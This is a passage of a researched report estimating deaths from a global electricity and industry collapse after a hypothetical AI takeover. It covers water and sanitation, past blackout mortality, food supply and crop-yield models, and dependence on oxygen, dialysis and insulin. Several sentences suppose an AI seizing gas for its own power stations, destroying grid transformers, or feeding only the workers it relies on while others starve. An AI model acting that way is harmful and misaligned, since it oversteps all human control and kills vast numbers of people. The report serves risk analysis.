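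Filling stations without a generator or a hand pump can't get fuel out of their underground tanks. This matters most to services running on backup generators. Hospitals and large waterworks commonly keep enough diesel on site for one to four days, though some have much less. Many of these generators were also built for short emergencies. A diesel engine running day and night may need new oil and filters every couple of weeks, so keeping it running also depends on having those supplies.

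### Water, sewage and disease

Taps can keep running for a while without power because many towns store treated water in towers or hilltop tanks and deliver it by gravity. The tanks often hold enough for between half a day and two days of normal use. Rationing would make the water last longer, but people tend to fill their baths when they hear that the supply is about to stop, which drains the tanks faster. A few cities get most of their water by gravity from mountain reservoirs and would keep some flow for much longer, at least on lower floors.

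During the 2003 blackout, Cleveland's main pumping stations lost power and the city had no backup pumps. Parts of the city lost water within hours, and officials told people to boil what they had. In Puerto Rico, Kishore and colleagues found that households went an average of 68 days without water and 84 days without electricity up to the end of 2017.

A person with nothing to drink dies in about three days, and sooner in heat. Few people in a blackout would die of thirst, though, because most live near a river, pond or well and would drink from it. In New York, 58% of residents have a torch and three days' food and water, according to the NYC Health Department. Once stored water ran out, the danger for most people would be drinking contaminated water.

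Sewage gets into water by several routes when the power is off. Many sewers need electric pumps to lift waste over higher ground. When the pumps stop, sewage backs up into basements and streets or overflows into rivers, and treatment works release it untreated. People whose toilets won't flush use buckets, yards and ditches. Pressure normally keeps dirty groundwater out of cracked water mains, but when it drops, the groundwater can seep in. Waterworks therefore have to flush and test their pipes after the pumps restart, so safe water comes back later than electricity. In Texas in 2021, where pipes had also frozen and burst, about half the state's people had their water supply disrupted, and many still had to boil their water after their power came back.

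Human waste carries the germs that cause cholera, typhoid and dysentery. Cholera may begin between half a day and five days after someone swallows the bacteria, and severe diarrhoea can drain enough water and salt from the body to kill within hours. Up to half of people with severe cholera die without treatment, but fewer than one in a hundred die if they get clean water with sugar and salts, or a drip if they are too ill to drink. Small children are especially vulnerable because their bodies hold less water. Boiling or bleach can make water safe to drink, but people in a city blackout may have no fuel and only a limited supply of bleach.

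Disease would spread faster in some places than in others, because the germs have to be present already. Cholera is rare in Spain and common in parts of Africa and South Asia, while the germs that cause ordinary diarrhoea are everywhere. Yemen had about a million suspected cholera cases in 2017, after war and fuel shortages had crippled its waterworks and sewers. About 2,200 people died. That proportion was small largely because aid agencies ran treatment centres and brought in supplies, and without them the outbreak could have killed many times more people.

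### Deaths in measured outages

Researchers have measured deaths in outages lasting from a few hours to several months. The ten-hour Iberian blackout is at the lower limit of what their methods can detect. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, including 98 among women aged 85 or over (95% credible interval for these women 21 to 167).

Spain's routine mortality monitoring gave a similar but weaker result. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found 147 more deaths than expected over the same three days, an increase of 4.2%, with an interval from 35 fewer to 330 more. When they calculated the three-day excess for 162 spring days in six years, the blackout ranked only twelfth. The clearest rise was among people aged 65 to 84, not the oldest. The blackout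 probably did cause some deaths beyond the official count, but chance could account for much of the excess.

New York City lost power at about ten past four on an August afternoon in 2003, with temperatures above 32°C, and the whole city did not have power again until the following evening. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated the effect on deaths using a statistical model of the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 that accounted for weather, season and long-term trends. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% during the blackout (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%), for a total of about 90 excess deaths.

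The risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, so the blackout had not merely brought deaths forward by a few days. According to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, Anderson and Bell suggested several causes, including the strain of climbing stairs, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and heat. They could not tell from their data which mattered most.

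The Texas state health department attributed 246 deaths to the 2021 winter storm, about two thirds of them to exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in the state with the number expected from earlier years and estimated 702 excess deaths in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978. This gap would be expected if doctors had recorded many of the deaths as ordinary heart or lung disease. Neither figure separates deaths caused by the blackout from those that would have happened even with the power on, such as deaths on icy roads or outdoors.

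*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with residents of homes that kept it. Residents of homes that lost power had about 25% higher odds of dying within seven days and about 10% higher odds within thirty. A second statistical model gave increases of 24% (5% to 47%) and 12% (2% to 23%). Homes that lost power may have had more storm damage, so the outage might not explain all of the difference.

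### Why the estimates for Hurricane Maria differ

Puerto Rico is the best-studied case of a modern population going without power for months. Its two best-known death tolls are 2,975, from death records, and 4,645, from a survey.

Kishore and colleagues ran the survey in early 2018. Interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members and asked who had died in 2017. They found 38 deaths between the hurricane on 20 September and the end of the year, an annual rate of 14.3 per thousand people. This was 62% above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Scaling the difference up to the whole island gives 4,645 excess deaths.

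The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 793 to 8,498, because each death in the sample represents more than 300 on the island. At the 2016 rate the sample would have contained about 23 deaths, so the estimate depends on roughly 15 extra deaths. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because no one was left in the household to interview. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740 (1,506 to 9,889). The researchers did not use death records because the government had stopped sharing them, according to Harvard's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018).

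*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018), a study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government, counted every registered death from September 2017 to February 2018. It compared the total with a forecast based on the previous seven years, which accounted for age, sex, season and how poor each municipality was. It estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

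Their main uncertainty was how many people were still on the island. The population fell by about 8% between September and February, according to their fuller report, George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*. When they ignored the sudden departures, the number of deaths they expected without the hurricane rose, and the excess fell to 1,191. The interval around 2,975 does not include this uncertainty, so the estimate looks more precise than it is. Even so, 2,975 is the better estimate, because it is based on thousands of recorded deaths instead of the survey's 38. It also lies well inside the survey's range, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

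Both studies found that death rates stayed elevated for months. In the poorest municipalities, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found 43% more deaths than expected over the whole period. Cowan and colleagues found increases of more than 100 deaths each from cardiovascular disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, sepsis and chronic respiratory disease, which fits a long loss of services better than injuries on the day of the storm. In the household survey, families reported that about a third of the deaths followed delayed or interrupted medical care.

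### Why a worldwide failure would be worse

In each of these outages, help came from places that still had power. Texans could drink bottled water from other states, and Puerto Rico received fuel, food, generators and repair crews by sea and air. Researchers have used Venezuela's nationwide blackouts in 2019 to test a model of food supply, but those blackouts also happened while the rest of the world was still producing fuel and spare parts.

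Moersdorf and colleagues study what they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, a worldwide failure of electricity that halts most industry. Diesel would then run out everywhere at about the same time, so an estimate scaled up from past blackouts would be too low, probably by a wide margin.

Puerto Rico's toll was a little under one death per thousand people over about six months. The same rate among eight billion people would mean roughly seven million deaths. A global collapse could kill a larger share. Hardly anyone in Puerto Rico starved, and most people could find something safe to drink, because ships kept arriving. Deaths could also rise steeply after weeks in which the toll had seemed modest. A ten-hour blackout threatens only people who cannot survive ten hours without power, but far more people are in danger once tanks, diesel and food stocks run out.

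Other errors would make the estimate too high. Maria's winds and floods killed people who would have survived a power failure alone. Hundreds of millions of people have no electricity now, and many more draw water from wells with hand pumps, so they would lose less than Puerto Ricans did. Communities would also adapt, for instance by digging latrines and sharing generators. These measures would reduce the toll in some places, but they could not replace the imported fuel and food that kept most Puerto Ricans alive.

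## Loss of food supply

Food would run short in two stages. In the first weeks and months, the world would still have plenty of food, but much of it would be in silos and warehouses far from the people who needed it, with little fuel to move it. After that, harvests would shrink as farmers ran out of diesel, fertiliser and pesticides.

Hunger kills more slowly than missed dialysis or dirty water. Ten Irish republican prisoners who drank water but refused food in 1981 died after 46 to 73 days. Small children and people who are already thin or ill die sooner. In most famines, infections kill more people than starvation.

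Even a small ration can keep people alive for months. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, 36 healthy young men ate about 1,570 kilocalories (kcal) a day for 24 weeks. They lost around a quarter of their weight and became weak and depressed, but all survived. They had clean water, heating and doctors, which people in a takeover might lack.

### Food in homes, shops and silos

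Most homes hold enough food for a few days to a few weeks. Shops rely on frequent deliveries, so they hold less than their full shelves suggest. Jehn's *The consequences of large scale blackouts* summarises a 2011 study of a hypothetical long blackout in Germany. Petermann and colleagues, who based the study on interviews with experts, expected many shops to sell out within a few days. Germany would still have large reserves of food, but trucks would lack fuel, and staff at head offices, warehouses and shops could no longer tell each other what they had or needed.

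Frozen food would spoil within days. Animals on factory farms could die within hours or days once ventilation, heating and cooling stopped. Many people would have food they could not cook, so Petermann and colleagues thought the authorities would need to hand out ready-to-eat meals.

Where a few large warehouses supply most shops, damage in one place can empty shelves across a region. Two supermarket chains sell 80% to 90% of New Zealanders' food and send it through a handful of distribution centres, according to Carbon News. An earthquake in Christchurch damaged the centres that served the South Island, so the chains had to ship food from the North Island. Farming regions are vulnerable too. People in South Canterbury consider it New Zealand's food bowl, yet 95% of the food people buy in one of its districts comes from outside the region.

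The largest food stocks are of grain. *World Food Situation* (2026), a monthly summary from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), forecasts that cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season will equal 32.4% of a year's use, or about 118 days. In December, FAO raised its forecast of those stocks to a record 979.9 million tonnes, according to Capital's *Küresel gıda fiyatları Kasım'da üst üste ikinci ay geriledi*. A kilogram of grain holds about 3,500 kcal, so if people ate all of the stocks and fed none to animals, everyone in the world could have 2,100 kcal a day for about six months.

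But China holds roughly half of this grain, while some countries that import most of their wheat have enough for only a few months. The forecast is the sum of what each country will have left just before its new harvest, when stocks are lowest. Northern silos hold far more grain in October than in June, and a collapse in June might also leave combine harvesters without diesel.

Conveyors have to lift grain out of a silo, trains or trucks take it to a mill, and the flour goes on to a bakery, a warehouse and a shop before anyone eats it. A village beside the silo could skip most of these steps by boiling whole grain, but a distant city would still need the grain delivered.

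### A model of long power cuts

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how food supply falls as a power cut goes on. It uses system dynamics, which treats a supply as stocks with flows in and out and recalculates them step by step as conditions change. The model links the electricity grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the human workforce.

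The systems that supply food depend on one another, so a power cut disrupts the others too, as it did in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. While people can still draw on stocks, the food supply can look fairly secure, and then it can drop quickly.

Blouin and colleagues tested the model on Venezuela, where a nationwide blackout began on 7 March 2019, lasted about a week in much of the country, and was followed by more blackouts. They found that the model reproduced the observed effects well enough to use on longer outages.

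Venezuela is a difficult test case, however, because its economy had been collapsing for years, and some of the fall in food supply would have happened without the blackouts. PRI's *Blackouts threaten death blow to Venezuela's industrial survivors* (2019) cites an industry group's estimate that companies were operating at less than 25% of capacity that year. Executives in the city of Valencia, some of them in the food business, described outages of more than ten hours a day and generators that could run only a fraction of a factory. A week-long blackout also can't test the model's predictions for month ten.

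Blouin and colleagues then applied the model to the United States. In one scenario, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, but engineers restore it within weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but the country could probably still give everyone enough calories if people shared the food evenly, partly because rich countries start with a surplus. US food supply is roughly 3,800 kcal per person per day, including waste, so a 40% cut would still leave more than 2,100.

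In the other scenario, a nuclear electromagnetic pulse hits most of the continental United States and recovery takes a year, which could cause famine. According to Jehn, food availability falls below half its earlier level in the slower of two recoveries. That would reduce the supply from 3,800 calories per person per day to less than 1,900, so people would get less than they need even with no waste and perfectly equal sharing.

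That famine would follow a 60% loss of electricity, whereas Petermann and colleagues described a complete blackout. Jehn thinks a complete blackout would probably follow the slow-recovery path or end in a total collapse of society. The model gives a single national figure, so it can't show regional differences, such as those between a well-supplied farming state and a starving city. Because both scenarios affect only the United States, ships could still bring food from elsewhere.

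The length of a blackout matters more than how suddenly it starts. Most people could probably eat enough if a takeover switched the US grid off and crews restarted it within a month, but they might not if the takeover destroyed hundreds of large transformers.

### Too few workers

Food can also fail to arrive because people stop working. In 2015 Huff and colleagues used a system-dynamics model to simulate the US food system during a severe pandemic, and found that losing more than 25% of the workforce could cause significant and widespread food shortages. This could happen because some jobs are hard to cover. A slaughterhouse that loses a quarter of its staff might run more slowly, but if those absent include its only refrigeration engineers, it might have to close.

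COVID-19 was a partial test of how the food supply withstands disruption. Sickness and closures reduced US livestock slaughter by up to 45% early in the pandemic, according to *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry*. Shops ran short of meat. Farmers had nowhere to send their milk, and the share they dumped rose from the usual 0.2% to 0.5% range to 2.5%. Yet over all of 2020, the value of the meat, eggs and milk that farmers produced was only 9% below forecast.

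This doesn't disprove the 25% threshold, because the worst labour losses were brief and mostly in crowded plants. Truck drivers and shop staff kept working, and governments told them they were essential. A takeover could keep many more people at home, for longer, in every part of the supply chain at once.

Automation helps with some labour shortages. *Impact of Epidemic-Affected Labor Shortage on Food Safety*, which models an epidemic in China, cites research that developed regions adapt faster when workers are absent, partly because machines do more of the work. In a takeover, this reliance on machines could become a weakness, because automated warehouses depend on software that might fail.

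### Harvests without industry

Modern farms depend on diesel for tractors and combine harvesters, pumps to water dry fields, and chemical plants that make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas and air. An AI that took the gas for its own power stations could therefore reduce harvests by cutting fertiliser production, even if it didn't interfere with farms directly.

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much yields would fall if industry stopped worldwide. They studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together supply 57% of the calories in the human diet. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and, for each crop, fitted an equation of roughly this form to data on existing farms:

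ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machinery + terms for temperature, moisture and soil

Because the left-hand side is the logarithm of the yield, each input multiplies the yield instead of adding a fixed number of tonnes. The researchers estimated the b values from today's farms, then calculated yields with the inputs reduced to the levels they expected after a collapse.

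The first year would be easier because some stocks would remain. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that farms would still have fuel for all their machines, but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. Irrigation that needs electric or diesel pumps would stop. People would slaughter most farm animals for food but keep those that could pull a plough, so there would be less manure too.

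From the second year, farmers would have no working machines, manufactured fertiliser or pesticides. In the model, they have one draft animal for every five hectares. Each animal produces about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year in its manure, or 8 kilograms per hectare. An intensively farmed wheat field often gets more than 100.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone |
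|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well in the first year because they take nitrogen from the air and need little fertiliser. Their yield depends more on machinery than on fertiliser, so it falls most when the diesel runs out.

Crop yields fall most on the richest farmland. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and 48% later, and parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%. Africa's yields start much lower, but they fall by only about 26% in both stages because many of its farmers already use little fertiliser and few machines.

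All these numbers are less reliable because the method compares places that use many inputs with places that use few, and these places also differ in other ways. For example, the model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without any pesticides. This is hard to believe as a causal effect, and may instead reflect farmers spraying most where pests are worst. The model also had trouble predicting low yields, which matter most after a collapse.

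The estimated losses are probably too small because the model omits several factors. Moersdorf and colleagues could not include seed varieties because they had no suitable worldwide data. Many farmers buy new hybrid maize seed each year because saved seed yields less, and they could not buy it if the seed companies stopped. Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* adds farmers' knowledge and methods of preserving food to the missing factors. Farmers used to tractors may not know how to work with oxen, and few modern cattle have the build or training for it. The model predicts yield per hectare, so it also misses any land that nobody manages to plant or harvest.

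The assumption about first-year diesel also looks optimistic. The researchers put world stocks at 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent and farm use at 111 million tonnes a year. Farms would need three quarters of the diesel, leaving one quarter for most heavy trucks, many waterworks and nearly all hospital generators. The researchers set petrol aside for essential transport, but diesel trucks can't burn it. If hospitals and trucks got more of the diesel, second-stage losses would begin within the first year.

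One error could instead make the model overestimate losses. Farms that use a lot of fertiliser usually have good seed too, so the equation may attribute some of the seed's effect to fertiliser. Losses might therefore be smaller than predicted while good seed lasted. Earlier research assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels and estimated a 60% loss. A long-term loss of between 45% and 60% seems more likely than one below 35%.

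### Lost imports

Smaller harvests would also reduce trade, so countries whose own farms suffered little could still lose much of the food they import. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled this by reducing each country's 2022 exports of the same four crops in proportion to its loss of yield. If a country's wheat yield fell by 30%, every importer got 30% less wheat from it. The model used the second-stage yields from Moersdorf and colleagues.

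They conclude that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. Their estimates for single crops are mostly a little lower, at 20% to 30% for wheat and rice and 20% to 40% for soybeans. Some African and European countries would lose 40% to 60% of their wheat imports. China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt would lose the most wheat by weight.

These figures cover only the effect of smaller harvests, so they are probably too low. A government whose people were hungry would probably export a smaller share of its crop. India banned most wheat exports in 2022 and many rice exports in 2023 over much milder worries. The model also assumes that ships still sail, although Petermann and colleagues expected German ports to stop almost completely when their loading equipment lost power. If exporters stopped selling or ports closed altogether, importing countries would lose all their imported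 food.

FAO forecasts world cereal trade of 507.7 million tonnes in 2026/27, about 17% of world use. Most people could therefore live on grain from their own country. Exceptions include many small islands and much of the Middle East and North Africa.

The models of power cuts, yields and trade are not fully independent. Denkenberger, who works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, is an author of all three papers. The trade model also takes its yields from the yield model, so an error in the yields would carry over into the trade results.

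### Whether the remaining food would be enough

Aid agencies plan for an average of 2,100 kcal per person per day. At that rate, 8.3 billion people need about 6.4 quadrillion (6.4 × 10¹⁵) kcal a year.

FAO expects a world cereal harvest of about 3.0 billion tonnes in 2026. This figure includes barley, sorghum and other grains that Moersdorf and colleagues did not model, and excludes soybeans, which they did model. These two amounts are similar, so the harvest of the four modelled crops is also roughly 3 billion tonnes. At 3,500 kcal per kilogram, that is about 10.5 quadrillion kcal, far more than people need.

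A loss of 35% to 48% would leave between 5.5 and 6.8 quadrillion kcal, a range from slightly too little to slightly more than enough. Farmers grow much more maize and wheat than rice, and those two crops lose the most. Weighting each crop by its tonnage gives an overall loss of about 30% in the first year and 45% later. The table shows what this would mean per person, with two further illustrative deductions.

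| Food from the four crops | Quadrillion kcal a year | kcal per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 10.5 | 3,500 |
| First year after the collapse | 7.3 | 2,400 |
| Later years, if people eat everything | 5.8 | 1,900 |
| Later years, if a fifth goes to seed and spoilage | 4.6 | 1,500 |
| Later years, if animals also get a third of the rest | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| What people need | 6.4 | 2,100 |

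The largest source of extra food would be the grain now fed to animals. FAO expected the world to use 1,574 million tonnes of maize, barley and other coarse grains in 2025/26, with 927 million tonnes going to animal feed and 234 million to food for people. Another 414 million tonnes were for other uses, including ethanol for cars, seed and waste. Meat from a pig or chicken contains only about a tenth of the calories the animal eats, so people would get far more food by eating the grain themselves.

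Hungry people would surely eat the maize that now goes to ethanol plants, which would probably have no power. They are less certain to get the maize now used as animal feed, because a farmer who cannot sell it may keep feeding it to pigs while people starve in a city 200 kilometres away. Slaughtering most of the animals early would save grain and provide meat, but without refrigeration people would have to eat, salt or dry the meat quickly.

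Spoilage would probably increase because farmers in wet climates rely on gas or electric heaters to dry their maize, and grain stored damp goes mouldy. Rats and insects also eat more stored grain when nobody can buy pesticides. Farmers would have to keep a larger share of a smaller harvest for seed. Sowing a hectare of wheat takes roughly 150 kilograms of seed, which is about 4% of a normal harvest and 8% of a harvest half that size.

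People might also need more than 2,100 kcal a day, because ploughing, weeding and harvesting by hand is hard work. If the average need rose to 2,500 kcal a day, the world would require 7.6 quadrillion kcal a year.

This calculation excludes potatoes, cassava, beans, vegetables, sugar, fish and grass-fed livestock. Even after heavy losses, these would probably add several hundred kcal per person per day, although some are hard to move or store (cassava starts to rot within a few days of harvest). Grain stocks hold another 3.4 quadrillion kcal, which could fill a moderate gap for a couple of years if people had not already eaten them while waiting for deliveries.

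With these additions, there might be just enough food for everyone if people ate most of the grain themselves. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) gives a much higher estimate, concluding that measures needing no industry could feed everyone several times over. That estimate is of what is physically possible, and achieving it would depend on people knowing what to do and having time to do it.

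The number of deaths would also depend on how evenly food was distributed. If the world had an average of 1,900 kcal per person per day but half of all people went on eating 2,900, the other half would have 900, and many of them would die. Hundreds of millions of people go hungry today even though the world grows far more food than it needs, mostly because they are poor or live in war zones.

Famines have killed millions without a collapse in the harvest. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, though the economist Amartya Sen argued that the province had only about 5% less food than its average over the previous five years. Wartime inflation had raised the price of rice beyond what farm labourers and fishermen could pay. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but few doubt that better distribution would have saved many lives.

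After a takeover, whoever controlled the remaining trucks and fuel would have great influence over who ate. An AI that fed only the workers it relied on could leave most people hungry even if there were nearly enough food for everyone.

### How food systems have coped with recent shocks

The US food system has handled recent shocks better than empty shelves suggested. Between 2018 and 2022, the country went through a trade war with China, severe floods, a pandemic and widespread drought. The engineer Deniz Berfin Karakoc and colleagues used federal freight data to track food shipments between US regions in those years. They found that distribution never collapsed, according to Arizona State University's *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held*. Trucks and trains kept running, and the system recovered from each shock within about a year.

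The problems arose where food was produced and where it was sold. Crops rotted because there were too few people to pick them, processing plants closed when workers fell ill, and shoppers bought more than they needed. Cities did worse than the countryside, where some families could collect food directly from small farms.

Annual data can hide a deadly shortage, since a person without food dies in about two months. No such shortage occurred here, so the finding is good evidence that the US food system can survive several serious problems in a row. But the electricity stayed on during all of them. Ivanov (2022), in *Blackout and supply chains*, argues that blackouts differ from other disruptions because they shut down several stages of a supply chain at once.

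A disruption is also affecting world food markets in 2026. TNOnline's *Índice da FAO de preços de alimentos recua 1,3% em novembro* (2026) reports that FAO's chief economist referred in December to interruptions in the global supply of essential farm inputs. So far the effect on food has been modest. *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026) reports that FAO's index of world food prices was 132.0 points in November, up 5.4% from a year earlier but 17.6% below its March 2022 peak. The 2026 cereal harvest was only 1.7% smaller than the previous year's record.

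Some of the record world stocks, however, are wheat that its owners have not managed to ship. FAO expects world wheat trade to shrink by 8.6% in 2026/27 and says that disrupted exports are adding to stocks in Russia and Ukraine.

A shortage of inputs also reduces harvests only after a delay. Much of the grain that people ate in 2026 came from crops that farmers had fertilised before costs rose. FAO (2026) reports that expensive fertiliser and fuel are affecting how much wheat farmers decide to plant, and its chief economist warned that high costs could reduce future production. After a takeover, the same delay would give people some months to save fuel, slaughter animals and plant more food before the first poor harvest.

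## Loss of medicines and health care

People who depend on medical treatment would begin to die long before anyone starved. A power cut can kill a person on a ventilator within minutes, while dialysis patients and people with type 1 diabetes usually survive for days or weeks without treatment. Most people who take tablets for HIV or high blood pressure could live for months or years without them. But hundreds of millions of people take these tablets, so losing them could eventually cause more deaths than the loss of ventilators, dialysis and insulin.

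### Ventilators and oxygen

If a ventilator stops, a patient who can't breathe at all without it can suffer brain damage after about four minutes and usually dies soon afterwards. Hospital ventilators have batteries that last half an hour to a few hours. After that, staff can squeeze air into a patient's lungs by hand, but each patient needs someone to do it day and night.

Many people with ventilators at home use them only during sleep and can manage for some time without them, but the mask itself can be dangerous. *Health System Factors Affecting the Experience of Non-Invasive Ventilation Provision* describes New Zealanders with muscle and nerve diseases who could not take off their own masks and feared suffocating if the power failed overnight. Some had a backup battery from their hospital, while others had to buy one for $700 or go without. There is no reliable worldwide count of home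 ventilator users, but a survey of 16 European countries in the early 2000s found about seven per 100,000 people.

Far more people need oxygen, for example because of pneumonia, premature birth or surgery. *Medical oxygen and respiratory support requirements for patients hospitalised with COVID-19* reports that 374 million people need it each year, and that in poorer countries fewer than one in three of those who need it get adequate treatment. If each person needs oxygen for about five days, roughly five million need it at any given time.

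Large hospitals store liquid oxygen in tanks that hold enough for a few days to a couple of weeks. Smaller ones use cylinders, or concentrators that extract oxygen from the air. A large cylinder holds about 7,000 litres, enough for one adult on five litres a minute for roughly a day. Concentrators stop when the power fails. *Implementation and 8-year follow-up of an uninterrupted oxygen supply system* describes a hospital in The Gambia whose backup battery could run one concentrator for 100 minutes, or five for about 23 minutes.

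Backup systems like this suit ordinary power cuts, which are mostly short. *Assessment of a storage system to deliver uninterrupted therapeutic oxygen* recorded 1,284 outages at a Ugandan hospital in 75 days. Although 98% lasted less than 100 minutes, the few longer than 400 minutes made up over 85% of the time without power. An oxygen reservoir covered the short cuts but ran out in the long ones, leaving 1,884 of 4,295 minutes uncovered. Solar panels with large batteries would supply oxygen for longer, and some hospitals in rural Somalia already make their oxygen this way.

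### Dialysis

About 3.6 million people were on dialysis in 2023, based on the rate of 44.3 per 100,000 in *The updated global burden of chronic kidney disease*. Clinics typically hold a few weeks' supply of filters, tubing and chemicals, but most can't store enough water or diesel to use it all. When treatment ends, potassium can build up until it stops the heart, or fluid can fill the lungs.

In So and Li's study of haemodialysis patients, the 50 who stopped treatment for psychosocial reasons lived a median of 8.5 days afterwards, compared with six days for the whole group. People whose kidneys still make some urine live longer, and *A review of supportive care for older people* cites one study in which survival reached 48 days.

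Some patients use peritoneal dialysis, in which the lining of the belly filters the blood. They can do it at home without electricity, using gravity to move the fluid, but they need regular deliveries of sterile bags. In a study by So and Li, patients lived a median of four days after stopping peritoneal dialysis, though many were also very ill.

In past wars, patients have died as medical supplies ran down over months. Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, was at war from November 2020 to November 2022 and under blockade for much of that time. Ayder Hospital had the only dialysis centre for nine million people in and around the region. *Dialysis Service in the Embattled Tigray Region of Ethiopia* (Berhe, Ross and colleagues, 2022) uses the centre's register to compare deaths before and during the worst shortages. In 2020, 28 of 110 patients died, compared with 43 of 81 in 2021.

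Staff cut treatment from two sessions a week to one a week or one a fortnight, and used each disposable filter six to eight times. They also improvised peritoneal dialysis for three patients, two of whom survived. The shortage may not explain the whole rise in deaths, because 69 of the 81 patients in 2021 were new and all 69 had started treatment as emergencies. However, the register leaves out anyone who died before reaching the hospital.

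The number of dialysis patients in Gaza fell from 1,100 when war began in October 2023 to 629 by November 2024, according to Mamode, Fernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) in *Gaza*. They cite a survey in which 42% of patients had gone an average of nine days between sessions. Some of the missing patients may have left the territory, and some would have died even in peacetime, though new patients would then have replaced them.

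Storms in places with working hospitals nearby have done much less harm to dialysis patients. Hurricane Sandy closed 306 dialysis centres in New York and New Jersey in October 2012. *Access to Care for VA Dialysis Patients During Superstorm Sandy* reports that 1.83% of patients in the affected areas died within 30 days, compared with 1.6% in the same month a year earlier. About 59% of the patients received an extra session before the storm. Thirteen hospitals in Brooklyn then gave 347 sessions to patients from closed centres, according to *Natural Disasters in the Americas, Dialysis Patients, and Implications for Emergency Planning*. *Maintaining Quality of Care among Dialysis Patients in Affected Areas* reports that only eight of 1,264 regular dialysis patients missed sessions in the first month after Typhoon Morakot hit Taiwan in 2009.

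As in Puerto Rico, most of these patients could soon get treatment elsewhere. Spreading treatment across many small clinics can help even during a war. In northwest Syria, 14 units served about 850 patients, half of whom could reach one within 30 minutes. *End-stage kidney diseases in areas of conflict* found that 28.7% of the patients interviewed had missed a session in the past year, a far smaller share than in Gaza or Sudan. But the researchers interviewed only living patients, so the figure excludes those who had died after missing treatment.

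### Insulin

Worldwide, 9.5 million people have type 1 diabetes, according to *Global type 1 diabetes prevalence, incidence, and mortality estimates 2025* (Ogle, 2025). Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take in sugar from the blood. Without it, the body breaks down fat instead and the blood turns acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis. People vomit, lose water and fall into a coma. Those who make no insulin can die within days of their last dose, while those who still make a little may live for weeks or months. Tens of millions of people with type 2 diabetes also inject insulin, but most still produce some and would survive longer.

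Patients who need insulin can stretch their supply by eating very little starch and sugar and taking smaller doses. *Diabetes and natural and man-made disasters* (Boulton, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that most people in Ukraine who needed insulin had enough for two or three weeks when Russia invaded in 2022, and recommends keeping enough for two or three months.

Each stage between the factory and the patient can fail in its own way.

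| Stage | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Suppliers make sugar, salts, enzymes, preservatives, glass vials and rubber stoppers | Farms, chemical plants and freight |
| Fermentation | Genetically engineered yeast or bacteria make insulin in steel tanks | Constant power for cooling and sterile air, clean water, computer control |
| Purification | Machines separate the insulin and turn it into crystals | Power, solvents and filters |
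| Filling | Machines dissolve the crystals and fill vials or cartridges in sterile rooms | Power for air filters, laboratory tests, batch records |
| Distribution | Trucks and planes carry the insulin at 2 to 8°C | Fuel, open roads and airports, shipping and temperature data |
| Pharmacy | Staff check the prescription and hand over the insulin | Refrigeration, patient records, ordering and payment systems |
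| Home | The patient injects it, usually several times a day | Needles, glucose tests, a cool place for spare stock |

Insulin supply depends on electricity most at the factory, where a long power cut can kill the cells that make the insulin and ruin the batch. Warm storage does less damage than many patients think. Manufacturers' data suggest that unopened human insulin keeps nearly all its strength for up to six months at 25°C and two months at 37°C, so the warm insulin that Puerto Ricans threw away after Hurricane Maria may still have worked. Patients in a takeover would do better to keep using warm insulin than to stop.

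A few companies make most of the world's insulin. Novo Nordisk's site in Kalundborg, Denmark, makes about half, according to the company's *Site Kalundborg*. Novo Nordisk also has production sites in the United States, France, Brazil and China. In December 2024 it bought three plants in Italy, Belgium and the United States that fill and package medicines, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Novo Nordisk Investing $1.2-Bn in New Mfg Facility in Denmark* (2025). But filling plants can't replace lost production in Kalundborg, because they need insulin made elsewhere.

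It is less clear how much poorer countries depend on the big companies. Access to Medicine Foundation's *Access to diabetes care for children and young people* (2025) reports that Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Sanofi have more than 95% of the market in low- and middle-income countries. IQVIA, a health data company, looked at 32 such countries and found that the three firms had more than 95% of the volume in 19 of them, but that other manufacturers supplied 31% in the remaining 13. The big three sold less than 60% of human insulin in China and less than 70% in India. If fighting destroyed Kalundborg, those two countries might keep many of their patients alive while others ran out. In a worldwide power failure, their factories would stop too. Having so few large factories would then help recovery, since restarting a handful of them and their suppliers could restore most of the supply.

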